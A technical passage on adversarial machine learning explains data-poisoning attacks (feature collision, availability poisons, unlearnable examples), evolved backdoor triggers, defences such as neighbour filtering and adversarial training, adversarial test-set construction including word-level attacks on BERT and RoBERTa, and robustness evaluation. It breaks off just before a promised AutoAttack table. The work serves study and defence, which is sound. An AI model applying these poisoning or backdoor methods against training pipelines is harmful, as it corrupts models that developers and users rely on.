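This search can find images of odd handwriting or an unusual view of an airplane, which no small perturbation of an existing image would produce. The true label is taken to be the class requested from the generator, but the generated image may not show that class clearly. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the images, but they describe no test with people, and the search produced millions of images.

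The fitness function steers the search toward images that fall between two classes, which people may also find ambiguous. A confident mistake, with probabilities of 0.98 for a wrong class and 0.01 each for the requested class and one other, scores 1.02, while an even split between two wrong classes scores the maximum of 2.

The fitness function also doesn't keep the latent vector close to those the generator saw in training. The vector's numbers start with a typical size of 1, and each mutation adds a random amount of the same typical size. Without selection, a number that has mutated four times would have a typical size of √5, or about 2.2. As the vector moves further from the values used in training, there is less reason to expect a recognizable image of the requested class.

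## Small changes to training data

The attacks described so far change the input to a finished model. An attacker with access to the training data can instead change what the model learns, which is called poisoning. An adversarial example is sometimes called a "poisoned" input too, but it affects only one query and doesn't change the model. Poisoned training data can affect the model's answers until someone retrains it on clean data.

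NIST calls attacks that use adversarial examples "evasion" and distinguishes them from three kinds of data poisoning.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Test inputs | The model mislabels the altered input |
| Availability poisoning | Training data | The model does badly on most inputs |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | The model mislabels a few chosen inputs |
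| Backdoor poisoning | Training data and test inputs | The model mislabels any input carrying a certain pattern, the trigger |

In a "clean-label" poisoning attack, the attacker can't choose the labels, so the altered images have to look right to whoever labels them. NIST also lists model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker alters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 1% is 500 images. Some attacks need far fewer, and others have to alter nearly the whole training set.

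### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, set out to make a network mislabel one particular image, the target t, without touching it. The attacker takes an ordinary image b from the class that the target should end up in, and alters it slightly to get the poison p:

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

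Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes just before its final layer. The first term moves the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps the poison looking like b, so that an honest labeller gives it b's label. A larger β keeps the poison closer to b but makes its features match the target's less closely.

The four-input classifier illustrates the trade-off when its margin is the only feature. Let b be the seed, with a margin of 1.0 and the label A, and let t be the target, with a margin of −1.0 and the label B. With β = 0.25, the best poison is at an L2 distance of 0.46 from b and has a margin of −0.97, almost the same as the target's. With β = 18, the distance falls to 0.24, but the poison's margin is 0, only halfway from the seed's to the target's.

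Someone then retrains the final layer with this poison labelled A. To fit it, the boundary has to move past −0.97, which will probably put the target in class A too. With a single feature, this shift would also mislabel every class B input with a margin between −0.97 and 0, which would be easy to notice. The network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked has 2,048 features, so its boundary can tilt to include one small region while nearly all other inputs are classified as before.

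Shafahi and colleagues retrained the final layer of Inception-v3 to tell dogs from fish, using 1,801 training images, one of which (0.06%) was a poison. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the attack worked every time. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two test images. They attribute the perfect success rate partly to the final layer having more weights than there were training images, which let it fit any label it was given, including the poison's.

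A single poison image failed when all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network were retrained. The early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's features stayed where they were. To prevent this, the attack used 50 poisons made from different images, each blended with a faint copy of the target at up to 30% opacity. This succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. Fifty images make up 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

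The attacker needs the network's weights but not the victim's training data. Having the weights is plausible when the victim builds on a published network. Otherwise the attacker has to guess at the network, and a poison that collides with the target in one network's features may not do so in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) handles this much as transfer attacks do, by making the poison collide with the target in several substitute models at once. It rescales each model's distances so that no single model dominates.

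### Filtering out the poisons

A feature-collision poison labelled "frog", for example, lies among airplane images in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses this mismatch to filter training images. It compares each image's label with the labels of its k nearest neighbours in feature space, and treats the image as suspect if its label doesn't match theirs.

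The choice of k matters because poisons with the same label can keep the filter from removing one another. If an attacker places 50 poisons around one target, the 49 nearest neighbours of each may all be other poisons. Clean images can then be a majority of the neighbours only if k is at least 99, and with a k that large the filter may discard genuine images from small or unusual groups.

The choice of model used to compute the features also matters. Shafahi and colleagues found that full retraining moves a single poison back among images with its own label, and that a successful group of poisons moves the target into the group. In both cases, the neighbours' labels then match the poison's. A tester should therefore compute the features with a model trained before the suspect data arrived.

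Checking overall accuracy won't reveal this kind of attack, because two more errors in 1,099 images look like ordinary variation. Testers who know which inputs an attacker would target have a better chance of finding it if they compare the labels those inputs get before and after each retraining.

### Adversarial examples as poisons

An availability attack is harder to set up as an optimization problem, because the attacker has to train a model on the altered images to find out how bad the resulting model is. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training one model on clean data, using it to make an ordinary adversarial example from every training image, and keeping the original labels. The victim then trains a new model on the altered images.

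With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and an L∞ limit of 8/255, this reduced accuracy on clean test images from 94.6% to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy only to 90.5%, so the damage comes from the particular patterns.

Fowl and colleagues attribute the result to the patterns that the perturbations add. If the attack changes a photograph of a dog until the first model classifies it as a cat, the photograph gains patterns that models associate with cats but keeps the label "dog". A new model trained on such photographs learns to associate these patterns with "dog", and then labels clean photographs of cats as dogs.

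Three of their results support this account. The new network fitted the poisoned images with 99.99% accuracy but classified only 6.2% of the clean versions of the same images correctly. When they perturbed the images in each class towards one fixed wrong class, the new network confused exactly those pairs of classes. When they relabelled each poisoned image with the class the first model assigned to it, test accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. The perturbations therefore contain patterns that help to classify ordinary images.

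Perturbing each class towards a fixed wrong class matters most when there are many classes. On ImageNet at 8/255, untargeted poisons reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 36.6%, while these targeted poisons reduced it to 1.5%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted attacks push most images into a few classes, which makes the patterns less informative and easier for the new model to ignore.

Any of the earlier searches could in principle produce such poisons. Square Attack averages 147 queries per CIFAR-10 image, so 50,000 images would take about 7.4 million queries. But the attacker has little reason to do this, because they own the first model and can use its gradients. A search that stops at the first wrong label might also produce weaker poisons than Fowl and colleagues' attack, which kept increasing the model's error for 250 steps.

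### Data that models can't learn from

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead adds noise that makes each training image easier for a model to fit. The noise is meant to protect personal data. Someone could add it to their photographs before posting them, so that a company that collects the photographs learns nothing from them.

This can work because training corrects a model less when the model already gives the correct class a high probability. With the usual loss, −log p_y, where p_y is that probability, training pushes up the correct class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y. This factor is 0.34 for an image with a p_y of 0.66. If noise raises p_y to 0.99, the factor falls to 0.01, and the model learns 34 times less from the image. Huang and colleagues find such noise by alternating between training a model for a few steps and adjusting the noise to reduce the model's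 loss further.

The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images after training on either clean data or images that each have their own added noise, limited to 8/255.

| Images | Trained on clean data | Trained on "unlearnable" data |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.0% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 14.8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.4% | 12.2% |

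Using one shared noise pattern for each class worked even better on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy to 16.4%. The model can then reduce its loss by learning ten patterns instead of the content of the images. However, a shared pattern is easier to detect, because averaging the images in a class reveals it.

Huang and colleagues found that error-increasing noise, made separately for each image, did not stop a network from learning, whereas Fowl and colleagues got their best results with it. The difference may arise because Huang and colleagues used 20 attack steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and simulated data augmentation. However, Fowl and colleagues report that many other settings also produced effective poisons.

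Both kinds of noise mainly keep the model from learning from the altered images and do little harm to what it learns from clean ones. When Huang and colleagues altered 80% of CIFAR-10, the network still reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when it trained on the clean 20% alone. This may be enough for someone protecting their own photographs. In a face-recognition test with 50 protected people among more than 10,000, the model recognized clean photographs of the protected people 16% of the time and of everyone else 86% of the time. But a system that compares two photographs still worked fairly well on the protected people, because it had learned how to compare faces from everyone else's photographs.

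A tester can use the same fact to notice poisoned data. Fowl and colleagues trained a network on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 and got 82.3% accuracy. Adding the other nine tenths in poisoned form raised this only to 85.3%, whereas clean images would have raised it to about 94.6%. If adding a large new batch of data to a small trusted set improves accuracy so little, something is probably wrong with the batch. This check needs test images from the trusted source too, because a test set split off from the poisoned data would contain the same misleading patterns, and the model would probably score well on it.

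### Adversarial training as a defence

Filtering by neighbours doesn't help when the whole training set is poisoned, because each example's neighbours are poisoned too. Fowl and colleagues tried several other defences against their class-targeted poisons on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.0% |
| Clipping the training gradients and adding noise to them | 24.6% |
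| Blending pairs of training images and their labels | 15.9% |
| Smoothing the images | 11.9% |
| Adding random noise to the images | 6.6% |

Adversarial training uses the worst changes it can find within ε of each image, which helps against poisoned training data. If a poisoned image is within 8/255 of the original, the original is also within 8/255 of the poisoned image. A model that gives the right label everywhere within that distance of the poisoned image must therefore label the original correctly.

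The argument fails once the poison's changes are larger than the ε used in training. For instance, a watermark at 30% opacity changes a pixel by 60 brightness steps where the two images differ by 200. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, since the 83.0% is well below the 94.6% from ordinary training on clean data. The drop is larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 that falls from 76.1% to 47.9% with adversarial training even when the data are clean.

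Adversarial training also undoes most of the protection from Huang and colleagues' noise, bringing accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduces noise designed to keep the loss low even after adversarial training changes the images to raise it as much as possible within its allowed range. People protecting their photographs are still at a disadvantage, because they can't alter a photograph after a company has copied it, while the company can retrain with any method that appears later.

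### What a fitness value costs

An evolutionary search for poisons has the problem that Fowl and colleagues avoided. Each fitness value may require a full training run, because a candidate's fitness is the error of a model trained on it. Twenty candidates a round for fifty rounds took 1,000 queries against a finished model, but would take 1,000 training runs here. If each run takes an hour, the search takes six weeks.

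An attacker can reduce the computation needed to evaluate candidate poisons by training one proxy model in advance. The attacker uses it to estimate each candidate's effect, either without retraining, as Fowl and colleagues do, or after brief extra training. The estimate can be wrong if the victim's model responds differently, so the attacker still needs to test the final poisons on a model trained from scratch.

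Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, reduce the cost in another way, by improving the poison and the model together. Their attack adds the same perturbation x to a fraction of the training inputs and tries to solve

max over x, with ‖x‖∞ ≤ ε, of min over θ of [training loss(x, θ) + λ‖θ‖²]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner minimum is ordinary training. Their method takes one step to adjust x so that the loss rises, then one step to adjust θ so that it falls, and repeats. It estimates both gradients from loss values alone, much as NES does.

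They tested this on logistic regression, a linear classifier. Poisoning 15% of the training data cut test accuracy from 94% to below 70%, about the same drop as when the attack used true gradients. The main runs used 50,000 rounds with five random directions per estimate, or about 600,000 loss measurements on batches of 100 examples. Each measurement takes almost no time on a linear model, but 600,000 would be far too many if each required a training run.

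Liu, Lu and colleagues prove that the method gets close to a solution, with an error that shrinks as the number of rounds, the batch size and the number of directions grow. The proof requires the inner problem to have a single, well-defined minimum. Logistic regression with the penalty λ satisfies this, but deep networks don't. The attacker must also be able to query the training loss at any parameter values, which few outsiders could do. The method is more realistic for developers who want to know how much a given poisoning rate could damage their own pipeline.

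### Evolving a backdoor trigger

Multi-objective evolution suits backdoor attacks because a trigger has to be strong enough for the model to learn and faint enough for people to miss. *LADDER* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) evolves triggers that also survive routine image processing. Here the attacker supplies training data but never sees the victim's model.

Each candidate trigger in LADDER's search is a set of small changes to an image's low frequencies, the broad variations in brightness that compression and smoothing mostly preserve. The search minimizes a model's loss on clean and triggered images, the trigger's L2 length, and the trigger's distance from the lowest frequency. For each candidate, LADDER briefly trains a substitute model on poisoned data, records its loss, and restores the original weights before testing the next candidate.

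As in the earlier multi-objective attacks, the Pareto front includes useless candidates, such as a trigger too faint for any model to learn. LADDER therefore favours candidates close to a region chosen in advance. On CIFAR-10, for example, the goal was a success rate (the share of triggered images that get the attacker's label) above 99% with an L2 length below 0.4. The success rate was at least 99% across five datasets, and it averaged 90.2% after processing such as JPEG compression and blurring.

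Evolution may not have been necessary, because the substitute belongs to the attacker, who can therefore use its gradients. Liu, Qiao and colleagues argue that gradient methods need a weight to balance strength against faintness, and that results change abruptly when the weight is between about 0.43 and 0.48. In their comparison, however, the gradient method altered pixels while LADDER altered frequencies, so the encoding could explain part of the difference in results. Dong and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm that evolves the positions and values of triggers for classifiers of network traffic.

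LADDER changes the labels of the images it poisons, so it is not a clean-label attack. A person checking a random sample could notice a dog labelled as a truck, but if 1% of the images are poisoned, a sample of 100 would contain none of them 37% of the time. Comparing the labels with those from a model trained on trusted data would allow the whole set to be checked. That check would fail against a clean-label backdoor, where the labels are correct.

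### A "backdoor" without poisoned data

Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, use the word "backdoor" for an attack that involves no poisoning. Their tool, BADAAS, leaves the victim's model and training data unchanged and looks for a single mask that makes the model do a different job when laid over every input. In NIST's terms, the attacker controls only test inputs. The results also differ from the usual adversarial examples, because the attacker wants a useful answer to a new question rather than a mistake on the old one.

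BADAAS uses genetic programming to evolve small programs. Each program is a tree that divides the image into rectangles and assigns each rectangle a change, such as a shift in brightness or colour. A program's fitness rises with the model's confidence in one label for the first group of images and in another label for the second, with a small penalty for deep trees.

In the first test, a digit classifier with no further training sorted masked images of the letters A and B into "4" and "8" with 96.5% accuracy. The second test used a commercial-grade filter for sexual and violent images. With the masks, its two labels separated photographs of Black and white people with 73% to 86% accuracy over three runs. For age and gender, accuracy was only 64% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Cerreta and Costa don't report how well the labels separated the groups without a mask, so it is hard to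 say how much the search improved accuracy.

They also note that all 12 of their runs on ethnicity linked white faces with the "unsafe" label, and suggest that the filter may be biased. But the fitness function as printed rewards one fixed pairing of groups and labels, so the runs could all agree even if the filter is unbiased.

The paper's description of the attack as fully black-box is doubtful, because mutations favour the parts of the image that matter most to the model, and the method cited for finding those parts normally uses the model's gradients. The search also takes up to 25.6 million queries, which would cost about $61,000 at the 2018 price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted. A service that monitors for large numbers of similar images would have a good chance of noticing the attack. Blurring or compressing the images would help much less, since mild blurring or compression reduced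 accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

### Models that keep learning after release

Test inputs become training data when a deployed model learns from what it receives. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, but it can send its own to people whose mail later trains the filter.

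Some models adapt within a single batch of inputs. Suppose the four-input classifier subtracts each batch's average margin before choosing labels, to correct for gradual changes in its inputs. In a batch of ten with an average of zero, an input with a margin of 1.0 gets the label A. If an attacker replaces another input, whose margin was 0, with one whose margin is 11, the average rises to 1.1 and the first input's label flips, even though that input hasn't changed. The attacker's own input need not be misclassified.

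This also complicates black-box testing, because a search that sends 10,000 queries to an adapting model may be giving it 10,000 training examples, which change the model during the search. An adversarial example that worked at query 200 may fail later, and a success may be partly due to damage the search has done to the model. The tester should freeze the model or restore a saved copy before searching from each seed. If neither is possible, resubmitting the unchanged seed at intervals will at least show whether its score is drifting.

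Dong and colleagues describe a general safeguard for systems that update themselves: test each proposed update, and keep the old version if the update fails. The protection depends on the test. If each update may lose up to half a percentage point of accuracy compared with the previous version, ten updates can lose five points without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the original release prevents this. Neither rule would detect a targeted attack like Shafahi and colleagues', which lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, unless the test also includes the inputs the attacker wants misclassified.

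## Building a test set from the examples found

A developer can save the adversarial examples from one search and run them on every later version of the model. This takes one query per example instead of hundreds or thousands. The examples work as a test set only if their labels are right and the developer has recorded how each one was generated.

### From seeds to a finished set

Take the earlier classifier that gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and a search that fools it on 630 of those 900. The tester can turn the results into a test set as follows:

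1. Draw the seed inputs at random from data the model didn't train on.
2. Submit each seed and drop those the model already gets wrong. Here, 900 remain.
3. Search from every remaining seed with the same limit and query budget. Save each success as an ordinary file and submit that file again, because rounding or compression can undo the change.
4. Show the changed inputs to people who don't know the intended labels. Drop any that they label differently or can't label. If they reject 63 of the 630, 567 remain.
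5. Remove near-duplicates.
6. Store each item with its seed, its true label, the model's answer, the exact model version, the norm and ε, the query budget and the random seed.

The fourth step also corrects the attack success rate from 70% to 63%. A search won't make this correction by itself. Bartlett and colleagues define the problem as requiring that the true label stay unchanged, but neither of their two fitness functions measures whether it does.

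Whether two examples count as near-duplicates depends on the attack. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, no pixel value differs by more than 16 brightness steps between two examples from the same seed, so it makes sense to keep only one per seed. Examples from different seeds can still repeat the same mistake. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, found that their network confused some pairs of classes, such as Persian cat and lynx, far more often than others. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion in their shortlist.

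The record should cover everything that affected the result. Song and colleagues, who made their examples with an image editor, specify the editor, its random seed, the language model that wrote the instructions and the query limit. The tester should also list the seeds where the search failed, because finding weak classes later requires that list.

### A fixed set or a fresh search

A model scores about 0% on a test set built by attacking it, because the tester kept only inputs it got wrong. If another model scores 80%, then 20% of the examples transferred to it. The 80% score may only mean that different perturbations are needed to fool that model.

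The four-input classifier shows how misleading scores on stored examples can be. Its weights are (2, −1, 3, −2), and a perturbation with signs (−, +, −, +) at ε = 0.13 flips its label. A second classifier has weights (2, 1, 3, 2) and the same margin of 1.0 on the seed. The stored example lowers that margin only to 0.74, so this classifier passes. A fresh search would find that lowering all four inputs by 0.13 brings its margin to −0.04. The two classifiers are equally fragile, but the first scores 0% on the stored example and the second scores 100%.

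Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks had a similar gap. A direct search reduced their accuracy to zero, but the network trained on separate data would score 57% on a fixed set of examples made against another network.

Even retraining the same model can raise its score. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark, AdvGLUE, from tasks such as judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked three versions of the language networks BERT and RoBERTa and kept only the examples that fooled all three, so those models score zero on the word-level examples. After they retrained BERT and RoBERTa with different random seeds, BERT scored 32% to 46% on the five kinds of word-level attack and RoBERTa scored 50% to 60%.

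Neither retrained model had a new defence, so the rise from zero is not a gain in robustness. The new scores aren't good either, since most of the tasks have only two possible answers and guessing would average about 47%.

A fresh search against each model avoids this problem but takes far more queries. With 900 seeds and a budget of 10,000 queries each, it takes up to nine million queries per model, while a fixed set of 500 items takes 500. The results also depend on how well the attack suits each model. In tests by Song and colleagues with at most 100 queries per image, an attack that had learned in advance from substitute models fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images but MambaVision, a newer kind of network, on only 20.9%. Their own image edits fooled MambaVision far more often, so the low figure doesn't show that it is robust in general.

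### Searching for varied failures

Software testers have built search tools that aim for a varied collection of failures instead of one failure per seed. For handwritten digits, many of these tools convert the image to smooth curves, move one of the points that control the curves, and redraw the digit, rather than editing pixels directly. The result can differ greatly from the seed while still looking like handwriting, so no ε bound guarantees that the label stays the same.

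*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that evolves pairs of similar inputs where the model gets one right and the other wrong. The paper calls the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours.

For each pair of inputs, DeepJanus calculates each input's margin from the model's probabilities, then multiplies the two margins. Margins of 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.03. Margins of −0.2 and −0.1 also give a positive product, 0.02, because both inputs are on the same side of the frontier. When the margins have opposite signs, the pair has reached the frontier and gets the best possible fitness, −1.

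A second fitness function rewards pairs whose two members are close together and that are far from the pairs already stored. If a new pair is too similar to a stored one, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose members are closer, which removes near-duplicates during the search.

Riccio and Tonella ran DeepJanus on two digit classifiers, one with 99.1% test accuracy and one with 84.3%. They asked people to read 90 of the digits each classifier had misclassified. People gave the intended label to 69 of the better classifier's digits and 82 of the worse one's. They were also less confident about the better classifier's digits, even when they read them correctly.

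The result was starker for their simulated self-driving car. Only 1 of the 142 roads on which the well-trained car failed met American guidelines for curves, compared with 56 of 229 for a poorly trained one. Testers should expect to discard a larger share of apparent failures when the model is better, at least with searches like this one that set no fixed limit on how much the input can change.

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) defines diversity by features that a person can name, such as how bold a digit's strokes are and how far it is rotated. The tool uses these features to sort digits into the cells of a map. It picks a random filled cell, alters the digit there, and works out which cell the new digit belongs in. It places the new digit in that cell if the cell is empty or if the new digit has a lower margin than the digit already there. Dong and colleagues call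 this general approach quality-diversity search. Unlike multi-objective search, it keeps candidates that behave differently even when they are no better on any objective.

The features have to match what people see. Three of the researchers rated 630 digits and compared their ratings with possible measurements. The number of light pixels correlated reasonably well with boldness (0.67). The best correlation for smoothness was only 0.05, so they dropped that feature.

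In one-hour runs starting from images of the digit 5, DeepHyperion found failures in more than 100 cells for every pair of features. With rotation and boldness as the features, it produced an average of 7,292 misclassified digits, compared with 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz, a tool that adds noise to pixels. These totals probably aren't comparable, because DeepJanus discards similar pairs. DeepHyperion also filled more cells than the others, but it was the only tool whose search was meant to fill them. Its main advantage is showing developers what kind of digit fails, such as a bold one that leans left.

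*DeepMetis* looks for inputs that the current model gets right but a faulty version would get wrong. Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) introduced faults into training, such as deleting 90% of the data or changing the learning rate. For each fault, they trained five faulty copies and evolved digits that distinguished these from the original. They counted a fault as caught if the difference in accuracy between 20 sound models and 20 faulty ones was statistically significant and more than small.

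The full set of 10,000 test digits already scored 100% for catching faults, so Riccio and colleagues removed the 5,187 digits on which the classifier was less than fully confident. This artificially lowered the score to 2%. Adding an average of 19 well-chosen digits per fault raised it to 89%, recovering most of the loss. DLFuzz reached 85% but needed 91 digits.

They also tested whether the new inputs exposed faults that the search had not targeted. The enlarged test sets exposed such faults in 82% of runs across two tasks, one involving digits and the other predicting where an eye is looking.

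### How many examples people reject

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people check the output of five tools. The study counted an input as valid if a person could give it any label from the task, and separately checked whether that label was the seed's. Two people judged each image, and the study excluded images if the two disagreed about validity. The "label kept" columns show the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

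| Tool | What it changes | Digits: valid | Digits: label kept | House numbers: valid | House numbers: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | Lighting and patches | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepJanus | Curves | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad | An image generator's latent vector | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | An image generator's early layers | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |

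The house-number images Sinvad generated looked real, but most showed a different digit from the seed, so the classifier's changed prediction was often correct. Only about 8% of the images were both valid and correctly labelled. This adds to the doubt about the labels in Nesmachnow and Toutouh's similar search.

DLFuzz kept only half the labels on house numbers even though it changes pixels. Riccio and Tonella point out that the pixel-based tools don't limit the total change, so small changes can accumulate. Some of the disagreement may also come from the photographs, which are small and often blurred. Every seed showed a 5, so the figures could differ for other digits.

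They also tested two automatic validity checks. Each uses a network to compress and rebuild an image, and rejects the image if it is rebuilt badly, treating it as unlike the network's training data. The checks accepted 84% of the images overall and agreed with people 78% of the time, which the paper calls a good match. But people also accepted most of the images, so a rule that accepts everything would have agreed with them 88% of the time, averaged in the same way.

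On handwritten digits, neither check rejected any of the 19 images that people agreed were invalid. One check also rejected 59 valid digits from DLFuzz, apparently because of faint noise on the black background. Neither is designed to detect that a 5 has become a 6, so people still have to verify the labels.

Text examples fared worse. Wang and colleagues rejected about 90% of the examples they generated for AdvGLUE, and in their abstract they attribute this to changed meanings and misled annotators. But by their own breakdown, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples for not fooling all the target models or for changing too many words.

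Five people then labeled each remaining example, and roughly 50% to 70% of the examples failed this check. About 30% to 40% failed because fewer than four of the five people agreed on a label, and another 20% to 30% failed because the agreed label differed from the original. All the filters together cut the success rate of the particle swarm attack on film reviews from 89% to 8%.

The four-out-of-five rule also rejects some good examples. Annotators qualified by labelling 85% of a set of unedited texts correctly. If each annotator has an independent 85% chance of labelling a text correctly, the rule would reject 16% of unedited texts. Mixing unedited seeds into the survey would let a tester measure this false rejection rate and subtract it from the rejection rate.

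### ImageNet-A and photographs nobody altered

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real, unedited photographs that fool image classifiers. These aren't adversarial examples in the sense used here, because they weren't made by perturbing a seed. Graduate students spent several months collecting them.

For dragonflies, the researchers started with 81,413 photographs labelled by users of a nature website. They removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or gave more than a 15% probability of being a dragonfly, which left 8,925. Limiting how often the same misclassification appeared cut this to 1,452, and they picked 80 of those by hand.

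Real photographs can still have wrong labels, and filtering by a model's mistakes makes this more common. Suppose 1% of the original dragonfly labels, or 814, were wrong. Nearly all of those photographs would pass the filter, because the network's correct predictions wouldn't match the labels, and they would make up 9% of the 8,925 left. The final check by hand is therefore essential. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the finished set correctly.

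| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about ten times as many images | 11.4% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% |

Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. The newly trained ResNet-50 wasn't used to filter the photographs, but it did almost as badly as the networks that were, so these photographs expose weaknesses that remain after retraining. Adversarial training against small pixel changes didn't help.

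These results date from 2021 or earlier. Larger models trained on far more images have since done much better, so 28.2% is a poor guide to how current models perform. Anyone planning to use ImageNet-A should first check whether it is still difficult for a current model.

### Using a fixed set, and when to retire it

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. If the current model scores 0% on a test set, its score can't fall, so the set can only show that a later version has fixed some of the mistakes. A regression test therefore needs inputs that the current model gets right, preferably only just. DeepMetis searches for such inputs directly, and every DeepJanus pair includes one, so both members of each pair are worth storing.

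Comparing two versions of a model on examples made from the older one favours the newer one, as happened with the retrained RoBERTa. It is fairer to make examples from each version and test them on the other. If the new version gets 60% of the old one's examples right, and the old version gets 40% of the new one's right, that is some evidence that the new version is better. Making the whole set from a third, unrelated model also avoids favouring either version, but both methods measure only how well examples made from one model transfer to another.

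Finding the classes a model is weak on requires a record of the failed searches. If a search tries 50 cats and 200 dogs and finds 40 adversarial examples of each, it has succeeded on 80% of the cats but only 20% of the dogs, a difference that the equal counts in the test set hide. ImageNet-A's class sizes don't measure weakness either, because people chose how many photographs to keep.

A test set should no longer be used to measure progress once models' errors on it are no more common than its wrong or doubtful labels. On ImageNet-A, where people score about 90%, a difference between models at 91% and 93% may reflect the labels more than the models. Such a set can still serve as a regression test, since a sudden drop in accuracy would be worth investigating.

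Developers should also stop relying on a test set once they have trained on it or repeatedly used it to choose between model versions. Wang and colleagues keep about 90% of AdvGLUE hidden and publish the rest, with all examples generated from the same text kept in the same part. A model that does much better on the public part than on the hidden part has probably benefited from seeing the public examples.

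Changes to the pipeline can also make a set obsolete. If a new version shrinks every image before classifying it, this may remove the stored perturbations, and the score will rise even if a new search would succeed as often as before. To check whether a regression set still works, a developer can use the idea behind DeepMetis and train several copies of the current model with a known fault. If their scores on the set are no lower than the original model's, the set can't detect that fault and needs new items.

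## Measuring robustness and spotting false results

When a search finds few adversarial examples, either the model is robust or the search is weak, and a tester can't tell which from the success rate alone.

### The two measures

If a classifier gets 930 of 1,000 test images right and a search flips 610 of them, the attack success rate is 65.6% and robust accuracy is 32%. The two measures are linked:

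robust accuracy = accuracy without an attack × (1 − attack success rate)

Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank two models differently. Suppose a defended version of the classifier gets only 600 of 1,000 images right without an attack, 330 fewer than the undefended version, and the search finds adversarial examples for 300 of them. The attack success rate improves, falling to 50%, but robust accuracy gets worse, falling to 30%. A paper on a defence should therefore also report accuracy without an attack.

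Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a search can fail even when an adversarial example exists. On the four-input classifier with ε = 0.13, only one of the sixteen sign patterns flips the label. A tester who draws ten patterns at random with replacement will miss it 52% of the time and wrongly count the input as robust.

Certified robustness is a lower bound established by proof instead of search. On the same classifier, moving every input by ε can lower the margin by at most 8ε, so no perturbation below 0.125 can flip the label. Proofs for deep networks are much harder. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation limits.

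In the best cases, the two bounds nearly meet. For one digit classifier that Croce and Hein tested, a proof guaranteed robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks lowered the measured accuracy to 93.96%. That leaves only 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. The classifier's developers had reported 96.38%, so their attacks had missed at least 242 adversarial examples.

### AutoAttack

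Most white-box tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and moves the image back inside the limit after each one. Croce and Hein identify a fixed step size and the usual loss, −log p_y, as two common reasons why it fails. The gradient of this loss can vanish when the model is very confident.

The earlier image, with logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, shows how this happens. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the label, but it brings the probability of cat so close to 1 that a computer stores it as exactly 1, and the gradient practically disappears. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the gap between the true class and its closest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For this image, the loss is −(2.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 0.1), or −0.53, before and after the multiplication.

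Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size, which halves when too few recent steps have raised the loss.
- The same method with a targeted version of the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with up to 5,000 queries.

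Square Attack uses only the model's scores, so it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, for four of the models.

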